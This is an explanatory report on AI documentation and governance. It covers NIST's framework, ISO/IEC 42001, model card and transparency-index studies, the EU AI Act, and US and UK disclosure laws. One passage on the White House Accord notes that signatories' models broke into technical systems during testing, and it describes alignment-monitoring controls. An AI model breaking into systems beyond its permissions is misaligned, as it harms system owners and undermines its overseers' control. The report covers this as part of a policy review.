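Its most concrete advice on documentation is under Govern 1.4, where NIST lists thirteen subjects for a documentation policy. Several also appear in a model card, such as scope, limitations, training data and test results. Others concern the organisation's choices: the business justification for a system, the alternatives evaluated, other systems that depend on it, and plans for monitoring and change. The lender's list of alternatives might show that a simple points table had performed almost as well as version 3 and would have been much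 easier to explain to applicants. A model card has no obvious place for that information. The further reading for this subcategory includes the papers by Mitchell and colleagues and Gebru and colleagues, so an organisation could reasonably use model cards and datasheets in its work under the framework.

The documentation questions vary in quality. Some have definite answers, such as who is ultimately responsible for an AI system's decisions and whether that person knows its intended uses and limitations, or how much a model's performance may drift from its original level before the organisation considers this unacceptable. A manager who could not answer these would have found a problem worth fixing. Almost any answer would satisfy other questions, such as to what extent a policy fosters public trust or the organisation has clarified roles and responsibilities. The question about roles appears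 under at least four subcategories in the Govern chapter alone, and a compliance team could easily write one paragraph and paste it into each.

Some of the chapter's other suggestions would help affected people more than anything in the Core does. Under Govern 1.5, NIST recommends giving people ways to contest outcomes and to opt out. Under Govern 1.7, which covers retiring systems, it recommends deciding which related material to keep, such as predictions and explanations. If the lender kept these for each application, it would have much of a decision record, though NIST's stated purpose is to let organisations understand or run a system after they retire it.

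A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology or sector. The best-known example is the generative AI profile, which NIST released on 26 July 2024. Dhiman counts twelve risk areas in it that are specific to generative AI or made worse by it, and more than two hundred suggested actions, each linked to one of the four functions. An organisation decides which of these actions to take. The profile would not apply to the lender's scoring model, which produces a number rather than text or images, but it would apply if the lender also used a language model to summarise applicants' bank statements for its loan officers.

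According to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, NIST published a concept note in April 2026 for a second profile, which covers critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to direct operators towards specific practices. The page mentions no profile for lending, so the lender is left with the general framework.

### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

An organisation that wants outside confirmation of its AI governance can turn to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It specifies requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. The standard has the same structure and cycle of planning, acting, checking and improving as the widely used ISO standards for quality management and information security.

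Dhiman describes 38 controls grouped under nine objectives. The organisation must assess its risks, and must also carry out an impact assessment for any system that could seriously affect individuals, groups or society. It produces a Statement of Applicability listing the controls it applies. An accredited body then audits the management system. A certificate is typically valid for three years, with a surveillance audit each year. The AI RMF has no equivalent to any of this, and does not require anyone to inspect the lender's records.

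A certificate is stronger evidence than an organisation's own statement, but only about the organisation's processes. The standard does not determine which uses of AI are too risky or how accurate a credit model must be. The lender could presumably get its management system certified even if its model were mediocre, as long as it assessed its risks, assigned responsibilities, monitored the model and corrected problems as the standard requires. The refused applicant would learn from the certificate that the lender has an orderly procedure for managing AI, but not what the model's error rates are or why she was refused.

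Dhiman warns against a related mistake, treating a certificate as proof that a system complies with the law. The EU AI Act sets requirements for particular systems, and an organisation can have a certified management system without meeting them. Risk ratings can also differ. Credit scoring is high-risk under the Act because it appears on a list of such uses, but a lender that measures its own system using the AI RMF might conclude that the remaining risk is modest. Dhiman recommends recording both conclusions so that a favourable internal assessment does not override a legal obligation.

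Much of the paperwork can still serve several purposes. In Dhiman's example of a credit-scoring system, one set of model documentation, performance and bias tests, decision logs and impact assessments supports certification, internal risk management and legal compliance, so the lender would not have to maintain three separate sets. Dhiman acknowledges that the scheme is conceptual and that no field study has yet validated it, so the size of the saving is unknown.

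### The revision of version 1.0

NIST is revising version 1.0 of the AI RMF and does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026. Saxton's (2026) private cross-reference to the framework, in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, last checked on 10 November, still lists the same 72 items. The Playbook will change only after the framework does.

Little of the Core uses the exact terms that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove. "Misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in it. The clearest target is the heading of Govern 3, which gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". Under Govern 3.1, a diverse team should inform decisions about risk, and under Map 1.2, the people who establish a system's context should reflect demographic diversity. Measure 2.12 concerns the environmental impact of training and running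 models, which is related to climate change but broader.

Deleting these three subcategories would have little effect on documentation. Two of them, Map 1.2 and Measure 2.12, call for it, so the number of subcategories that do would fall from 37 of 72 to 35 of 69, still about half. Changes to Measure 2.11 would matter more to the lender. Under that subcategory, organisations evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. It contains none of the terms the plan listed, but its subject is close enough that NIST might rewrite it. Without it, the framework would no longer specifically call for the comparison between groups A and B.

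The framework's name may also change. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" and use "super intelligence" instead. NIST (2026) already used the new term in a 9 November bulletin announcing a draft report on attacks against "SI systems". Organisations that refer to the AI RMF in contracts or policies would do well to cite the version number.

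### The White House Accord

On the day of that order, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding. It would not cover the hypothetical lender.

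The two-page text describes four layers of oversight. The first is internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also ensure that their models do not break into technical systems, after several signatories had disclosed such incidents during testing. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an external auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

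The third and fourth layers are stricter than their counterparts in the AI RMF. Measure 1.3 calls for assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, so an organisation need not use outsiders. The Playbook mentions board committees only as an option.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board oversight is less firm, as the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by the same January date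 to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may at first have no agreed standard for judging the controls. The standards are also internal, so they may differ between companies, although the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common practices. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Their reports will go to the board committee, and Mascellino and Stan describe no commitment to publish them.

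## What published documentation discloses: evidence from counts

Templates and frameworks set out what organisations should record. To count how much of this reaches the public, researchers collect published documents, choose which fields or indicators to look for, and score each field or indicator as present or absent, sometimes with a middle grade for a brief mention.

Such scores do not measure whether the text is true. If the invented lender halved every error rate in its published model card, the card would score as well as an accurate one. If the lender did not publish the card, the count would not include it. Counts are better evidence of what readers lack than of what they can rely on, because readers cannot learn test results from a card that omits them, whatever the developer's reasons.

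### Hugging Face in 2022

Hugging Face is the obvious place to count model cards because it hosts so many and encourages a common template. Two teams counted them there within three months of each other.

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) examined all 55,280 models on Hugging Face on 4 July 2022. Only 21,902 of them (39.62 percent) had a non-empty card. Two of its authors then sorted the sections of 378 randomly chosen cards by hand, using the template of Mitchell and colleagues. Almost all of these cards (93.7 percent) had a section on model details, and more than half had sections on training data and intended use, but only 6.9 percent had one on metrics. Sections on ethical considerations and on caveats and recommendations each appeared in a single card (0.3 percent). The intended-use section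 was present but empty in 31 percent of the cards.

*What's documented in AI?* covers 74,970 models as of 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, about 43 percent, had model cards, but those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The study used a program to identify the sections in each card by searching for keywords.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
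| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Environmental impact was the rarest section, and software had written most of the 639 examples, 542 of which matched the standard text of two model-building tools. A topic analysis found performance results in only 26.9 percent of evaluation sections, or about 4 percent of all cards, and these were mostly averages over a whole test set. Results broken down by group, which Mitchell and colleagues made central to the model card, must therefore have been very rare.

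The two studies differ on some figures. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found a section on evaluation data in 42.3 percent of their cards, compared with 15.4 percent for evaluation in the larger study. For caveats and limitations, the figures are 0.3 and 17.4 percent. Sorting cards by hand and searching them for keywords evidently measure different things, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But in both studies, developers wrote far more about how they trained a model than about what could go wrong with it.

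The larger study also tested whether fuller cards attract users. A co-author employed by Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team then compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with downloads of 92 similar models whose cards were unchanged. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 11 to 48 percent), while the comparison models showed no clear change. In another batch of 26, uploaded a week earlier, downloads rose by 2.2 percent, slightly less than the 2.4 percent rise among the comparison models.

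The study's suggested explanation, that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the batch of 26, is not very convincing, because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and should have affected the comparison models as well. Because only the smaller batch showed a clear result, the test is weak evidence that fuller cards increase downloads, and it cannot show whether anyone chose a more suitable model. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the study, omits the test from its abstract.

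### Model cards since 2025

All but two of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 had a model card, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download. Popular models were already much more likely than others to have a card in 2022, so this is less of an improvement than it seems.

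Chae and colleagues searched the cards for safety keywords taken from NIST's generative AI profile and found safety-related content in 376 of the 500 (75.2 percent). A keyword search does not distinguish test results from disclaimers, and they criticise many safety sections for giving general warnings without saying what the developer tested or how the model failed. Within this sample, the number of keywords was almost unrelated to a model's popularity. It depended much more on the developer, with Meta and Google using many and Alibaba's Qwen team using few.

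The paper focuses mainly on companies that build on these models, because they often cannot tell where a model came from. Developers commonly train models on text written by other models, or on other models' judgments of which answers are good, and rarely disclose this in any standard way. If the second bank adapted such a model to summarise bank statements, it could inherit faults from an earlier model without knowing that model existed. Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that would list the model's origins first, then its observed behaviour when people try to misuse it.

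Companies may also struggle to find out what a developer allows. Only 106 of the 500 cards referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses. Alibaba has one for its Qwen models, which make up about a fifth of the sample. Their cards do not mention it, and most of their licences are standard open-source ones that place no limits on use.

Model cards can be hard to compare even when they contain the same information, because they may put it under different headings. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 947 section names in 100 Hugging Face cards, including 97 for information about how to use a model. They graded each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent. Architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements appeared in more than 90 percent of the cards. Safety evaluation appeared in about 65 percent, often only superficially, and interpretability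 appeared in about 20 percent.

Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, studied far fewer cards in more depth. They drew 43 requirements from 26 guidelines on AI ethics and other documents, and checked ten cards against them. Five were a random sample of cards that earlier studies had praised, and five were for models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. Between them, the praised cards covered 13 of the 43 requirements and the trending ones covered 11. All ten described the quality of the training or evaluation, but none described a procedure for contesting harmful outputs or addressed explainability, such as how the model's predictions could be explained and to whom.

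The sample is small, and one author did most of the coding in each round. The list is also demanding. Some of its items, such as how people learn that they are dealing with an AI, depend more on the deployer's system than on the model, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a developer wrote a bad card. Still, the blank on explainability matters. If the refused applicant's lender had bought one of these models, the card would not have helped its staff explain her refusal.

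### The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

Hugging Face has cards from thousands of accounts, many of them belonging to individuals. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers only 13 major companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products depend. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards.

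The team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports for six more from public sources. The other ten, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, declined or did not reply and received no score. Two team members independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4 percent and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then respond to their draft scores, and their responses raised the average score by almost 10 points.

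| Company | Score out of 100 | Weights of main model | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Open | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Closed | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Open | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Closed | Index team |
| Google | 41 | Closed | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Closed | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Closed | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Open | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | Open | Company |
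| Alibaba | 26 | Open | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | Closed | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | Closed | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | Closed | Index team |

The average score is 40.69. In one passage, Wan and colleagues give lower scores for Anthropic (43) and Meta (28) than in the table, but only the table's scores match this average. The figures for DeepSeek and Alibaba can be calculated from the paper's other numbers.

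Training data was the weakest topic. Companies earned an average of 15 percent of the available points for disclosing its basic properties, such as size and mix of languages, and eight of the 13 earned none. Averages were also low for data on how people use the models (25 percent), computing power (26 percent) and the models' wider impact (29 percent). Ten companies disclosed none of the key information about the environmental effects of training. Companies did best on safeguards for those who build on or use their models (75 percent), and on release practices and acceptable use policies (69 percent each).

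Twelve companies published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for disclosing basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture, even though many of the companies publish model cards or technical reports.

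A company can earn a point without disclosing a figure if it states that it does not have the figure and names the party that does, such as its cloud provider. Familiarity with the index probably also helps. The team gave companies sample answers for the first time in 2025, and almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of those samples. IBM and Google each have a partnership with the Stanford centre that runs the index. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say that it did not affect the scores.

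A different list of indicators can give the same company a very different score. Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models and put xAI at about 80 percent. Part of the gap may be due to newer models, since the index scored Grok 3 and their review of leading developers covers Grok 4.1. The weights also matter, because safety evaluation and critical risks make up 45 percent of their total, whereas the index gives about a third of its points to data, computing power and other resources, on which xAI earned at most 3 points out of 34.

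Mamirov and colleagues also relied on three language models, which graded each topic by majority vote for less than $3 in total. Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent for gathering information and found it useful but error-prone. For five of the six companies it covered, the agent found more information that the human team had missed than the team found that the agent had missed. But it also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, which would raise scores if nobody removed it before grading.

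### Did transparency fall after 2024?

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the team's own summary, features the latest fall in its title. Transparency probably did decline, but the 18-point drop exaggerates how much.

Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same from 2024 to 2025. Another 55 were new, and the other 36 were modified, merged or split versions of old ones. The team deliberately made several indicators stricter. In 2024, for example, a company could earn a point for describing a few of its model's abilities in general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for.

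The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new in 2025, and all four scored below the average. The paper gives enough information to compare both years' scores for eight companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. Their average fell from about 53 to 47, a third of the headline drop. Individual scores moved much more, with IBM up 31 points and Mistral down 37.

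The way the team gathered information also affected the scores. In 2024, all 14 companies wrote their own reports, and many included information they had never published. In 2025, the seven companies that wrote reports averaged 54 points and the six that did not averaged 25. Some of this gap reflects information that only an insider could supply, such as an organisation chart. But companies that wrote reports also did better on six indicators that outsiders could easily check, such as whether the developer had released its code or weights, averaging 4.6 points against 3.5. Companies that decline to write reports therefore seem somewhat more secretive in general.

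The best evidence of a decline comes from the unchanged indicators. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported a training set of 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power. In 2025, neither company disclosed this information. Meta had stated the type and number of its chips, but now stated only the type. Mistral lost the point for open weights because its main model was now closed, which is a change of business strategy more than a failure to document. These are only a few cases, but in each one outsiders could learn less about the company's main model than a year earlier.

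A 2026 edition would help, particularly if it kept the 2025 indicators, but none appears to have come out by early December 2026. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), presents the December 2025 paper as current.

### Reasons for withholding information

Several companies now acknowledge that there is information they do not disclose, and some explain why. For each of 27 indicators, Anthropic said that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects the company's competitive advantages. Amazon acknowledged 33 gaps and Google acknowledged 30. Google gave more specific reasons for some of its gaps. It argued that details of training data could help attackers plant harmful material in it, and that figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets or help people reverse-engineer its models. It also said that the industry has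 no standard way to report environmental effects.

Wan and colleagues add another motive for withholding information, legal risk, which companies are less likely to mention. Several developers face copyright lawsuits, and publishing a list of training data may give the plaintiffs evidence. Results of risk tests could similarly help people who sue over harm, while good results on capability tests help to sell the product. These incentives fit the pattern of disclosure rather well.

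These pressures do not fully determine how much a company discloses, because scores vary widely even among companies with similar release policies. IBM and Meta both release the weights of their main models, but IBM's score rose from 64 in 2024 to 95 in 2025, while Meta's fell from 60 to 31. Writer, like Google and OpenAI, keeps its weights closed, yet it earned every point for computing power, where OpenAI earned none. The disclosures by IBM and Writer suggest that sharing information on these topics is not ruinous.

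However, IBM and Writer may have less to lose from disclosure. IBM put the total cost of the model it reported on at about $10 million, which is low for this industry, and the developers whose models probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about that computing power. The three top scorers also sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build on it and therefore have reason to ask about its data and tests, as most chatbot users do not. The trade-secret argument thus seems reasonable for the computing power and architecture of the most advanced models, though outsiders cannot check how much disclosure would harm the developers.

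The competitive reason for withholding information is much weaker for other topics. Anthropic published an analysis of a million conversations with its models and earned 60 percent of the points for usage data, while Google, a close competitor, earned none. Security concerns also leave room for some disclosure. Anthropic and Google both withhold some details on security grounds, but they and six other companies describe how they protect their model weights from theft.

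Even developers that give their models away tend to withhold their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases and reports that none included the training data account required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model. This release shows that full disclosure is technically possible, but a public body is under less commercial pressure than a company.

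The effort required is not a persuasive excuse for large companies. One company declined to take part in the index because its team was too busy, but two startups, AI21 Labs and Writer, wrote full reports within a deadline of four to six weeks and outscored Google, Amazon and Meta. Effort is a better reason for an individual who uploads a model to Hugging Face in their spare time. The 40-minute cards in the download test show that a basic description takes little time, but testing a model separately for each group of people takes much more work.

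Chae and colleagues consider a broader objection, that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often impose burdens without informing anyone. They reply that model card readers are technically skilled. This is a fair answer for the second bank, but it doesn't much help the refused applicant. Like Mitchell and colleagues, they want outside audits to back up what developers write about their own models, and they also suggest checks by the platforms that host the cards.

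## Documentation required by law and evidence on compliance

Most of the documents counted so far were voluntary, but a few governments now require documentation. How much these requirements help an outsider depends on what the organisation has to write, who can read it and what happens if it is missing. The EU's AI Act requires more detail than any of the templates above, but mostly for regulators. New York City requires only a short public audit and a notice from employers that use automated hiring tools, but its law is the only one discussed here with much evidence on compliance.

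### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest documentation duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, education and credit assessment. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. If the invented lender operated in the EU, its loan-screening system would come under Annex III. The lender would be both the system's deployer and its "provider", roughly the Act's word for a developer.

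*Article 11*, published by the European Commission, requires a provider to write technical documentation before putting a system on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, clearly enough for national authorities and notified bodies (organisations that EU governments designate to assess products) to check. Deployers and affected people are not among the intended readers.

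The Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents of the required documentation under nine headings. The provider must describe the system's purpose, version and connections to other software, and explain the main design choices, the reasons for them, what the system optimises for and the relevance of its parameters. The annex also requires datasheets on the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data. Test records must include the metrics, potentially discriminatory impacts, and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Other items include foreseeable harms, human oversight, risk management and monitoring after release.

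Annex IV requires much more than NIST's draft template for models, which leaves out whole systems and makes results by group optional. It covers the system and, where applicable, requires accuracy figures for the specific people or groups the system is meant for. The lender's file would probably have to include separate results for groups A and B. It would presumably also include the 8 percent threshold, as one of the "main classification choices", and the loan officer's role, as part of human oversight.

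For most Annex III systems, however, no outsider has to read the file before the system goes into use. Notified bodies currently deal only with the biometric ones, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. The lender would assess its own compliance, and an authority might never ask to see the file.

### What deployers and the public receive

The second bank, which buys the lender's system, would receive instructions for use. *Article 13*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", wording that also appears in RGPD's copy of the article. They cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and the human oversight it needs. US rules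 on clinical prediction tools have also directed information to the people who use a tool at work. The instructions resemble a good model card, but a provider can be fined for leaving them out.

The bank would be entitled to more if it changed the system so much that it became a provider itself. The 2026 amendments specify that the original provider must then give the bank enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. An original provider is exempt if it has clearly stated that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. If the bank turned general document software into a credit-scoring tool, the supplier could use this exemption, and the bank would have to manage without the supplier's records.

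The public can get some information from an EU database in which providers register Annex III systems. The entry for a credit-scoring system includes its purpose, a brief description of its inputs and logic, and the instructions for use. If the refused applicant knew which system had assessed her, she could therefore read roughly what the second bank reads, but not the technical documentation. The Act also gives some affected people a separate right, with its own conditions, to an explanation of a decision.

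A body that enforces equality law could obtain more. Under the amended Article 77, it can request documentation through the authority that supervises the system if it needs the documentation to do its job. An applicant who suspected discrimination could complain to such a body and benefit from the records without seeing them.

The database will contain less about systems that providers consider exempt. A provider that concludes an Annex III system poses no significant risk must still document the assessment and register the system. The original Act also required the public entry to include a short summary of the provider's reasons. The 2026 amendments removed this requirement, on the argument that registration should be simpler and more proportionate. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but outsiders will find it harder to challenge a doubtful exemption. The lender could not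 claim this exemption because its system profiles individuals, and the Act always treats Annex III systems that do so as high-risk.

### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's *Article 53* requires their providers to prepare separate documents for authorities, companies that build on the model, and the public. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law.

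| Document | Who writes it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Provider of a high-risk system | Authorities and notified bodies |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployers, and the public for most Annex III systems |
| Model documentation (Article 53) | Provider of a general-purpose model | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
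| Information for integration (Article 53) | Provider of a general-purpose model | Companies that build the model into their own systems |
| Summary of training content (Article 53) | Provider of a general-purpose model | The public |

The documentation for authorities must include the results of the model's evaluation. The requirements are looser for the documentation given to companies that build on the model. The Commission's *Annex XII* lists its minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, usage policy, architecture, number of parameters, and the type and origin of its data, but not test results. Article 53 also requires the information to give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. That would be difficult without any results, but a provider has some room to decide what is enough.

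Providers of models under a free and open-source licence do not have to produce either of these two documents if the weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk. This exception may cover some of the popular open-weight models whose cards said little about safety testing. Providers of exempt models must still publish the training summary. It covers the topic on which companies scored worst in the 2025 transparency index, but it will not satisfy researchers who want the data itself.

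Providers can use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The code published in July 2025 includes a Model Documentation Form, which puts the required information in one place and shows whether each item is intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. Signatories commit to keeping the form up to date. The code encourages them to consider publishing some of the information, but doesn't oblige them to. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on their index than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. This is weak evidence that the code works, since more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

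### When the EU duties apply

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 113*, which reproduces the original timetable. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models a year later. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU adopted an amending regulation that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The regulation attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The National Law Review confirms that the December 2027 date covers employment and credit assessment. No provider has therefore had to produce an Annex IV file under the Act, so compliance cannot yet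 be measured.

Even after December 2027, many systems will have no such file. The rules apply to a system already in use only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. If the lender put version 3 into service in November 2027 and left the design alone, it could keep using the system for years without writing the documentation. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

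Smaller companies will be able to submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The Commission has to write the form and will decide how much of the full documentation's detail to keep. This seems a reasonable concession for a start-up with ten employees, but a small company's hiring software can still screen a very large number of people.

Under the Act, a provider that neglects its duties for a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies face the lower of the two. The maximum is lower for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. Omissions and errors in model cards on Hugging Face carry no comparable penalty. The threat of fines will matter only if authorities ask for the files and have staff who can judge their quality.

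### California and Colorado

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, puts more emphasis on public documents. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that covers the model's intended uses and summarises the risk assessment, including any role outside evaluators played.

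The law allows companies to remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from these documents, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, a safeguard that model cards lack on their own. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation. The White House accord described earlier covers some of the same companies and risks, but it is voluntary.

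The law has a narrow scope. It defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A lender's model that wrongly refused loans to thousands of people would fall outside that scope, as would a frontier developer's error rates on ordinary tasks.

Colorado took a different approach in a 2024 act on discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. The original text gave companies a defence if they found and corrected a violation themselves and otherwise complied with the NIST AI RMF or a similar framework. Dhiman notes that the act also recognised ISO/IEC 42001, and that Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026. The defence would have given companies a strong reason to use such a framework and keep proof of it.

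It would also have forced courts to decide how much of the AI RMF a company had to follow, since NIST sets no minimum. The act was not due to apply until 30 June 2026, so courts had little or no time to consider this question before the law changed.

### The UK's public records

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard comes closest to a public document about a whole system. It is a template for public bodies to explain the algorithmic tools they use. A record covers who owns the tool, what it does, how staff use its output, what data it relies on, and which risks the organisation has identified. Although NIST left system documentation out of its draft, the UK template suggests a government can at least define a usable format for its own tools.

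Since 2024, UK central government departments have had to use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The requirement is government policy. It has some exemptions, for example for national security, and there is no fine for a missing record. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that departments and other bodies had published only 33 records by January 2025. The register has grown since then.

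Thirty-three records is probably low for the whole of British government, but nobody can calculate what share of the required records is missing without a complete list of the tools that departments use. Researchers have studied the same problem much more closely with New York City's law on hiring tools.

### What New York City requires of employers

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law covers automated tools that help employers choose people to hire or promote. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and post the results on its website. It must also notify candidates at least ten business days before it uses the tool. The law does not guarantee that candidates can be assessed by a person instead.

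The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. Suppose a tool reviews applications from 500 men and 450 women and selects 200 of the men and 135 of the women for interview. The selection rates are 40 percent for men and 30 percent for women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.75. If the tool produces scores instead of selections, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but need not cover age or disability.

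US regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and may lead to an investigation. The invented tool's ratio is 0.75, and it would have reached 0.8 if the tool had selected nine more women. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer could post the 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

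An impact ratio is less informative than the error rates in a model card because it does not account for who was qualified. If the tool wrongly rejected many qualified female candidates but selected enough unqualified ones, the ratio could still look acceptable. In the lending example, approval rates of 78 and 63.5 percent would give a ratio of about 0.81, even though the model's error rates were the same for both groups.

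Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant, so the potential cost to an employer is unclear. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly in response to complaints, and candidates cannot sue under it.

### A search of 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to find these documents as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking at its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The research team then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

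| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents in a form that met the team's understanding of the law.

The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer well-known internships, so it does not represent all employers in the city. It also included employers the team had found in an earlier search for audits, which may have raised the number of reports. However, the students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

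The documents were hard to find even when they existed. Students often spent their full 30 minutes without finding them, after clicking through an average of 17 pages for notices and 19 for audit reports. Employers put them in page footers, lists of frequently asked questions and downloadable files, often among privacy notices and diversity statements. Only 31 percent of the documents that students thought might be audit reports actually were. The team found two of the 18 reports only after contacting employers.

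Candidates who did find a report would probably have learned little from it. Most reports were tables of selection rates and impact ratios with little explanation. Wright and colleagues judged that none explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. They also pointed out that candidates have nothing to compare the numbers with, because no law requires employers to disclose the bias of human recruiters.

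### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach
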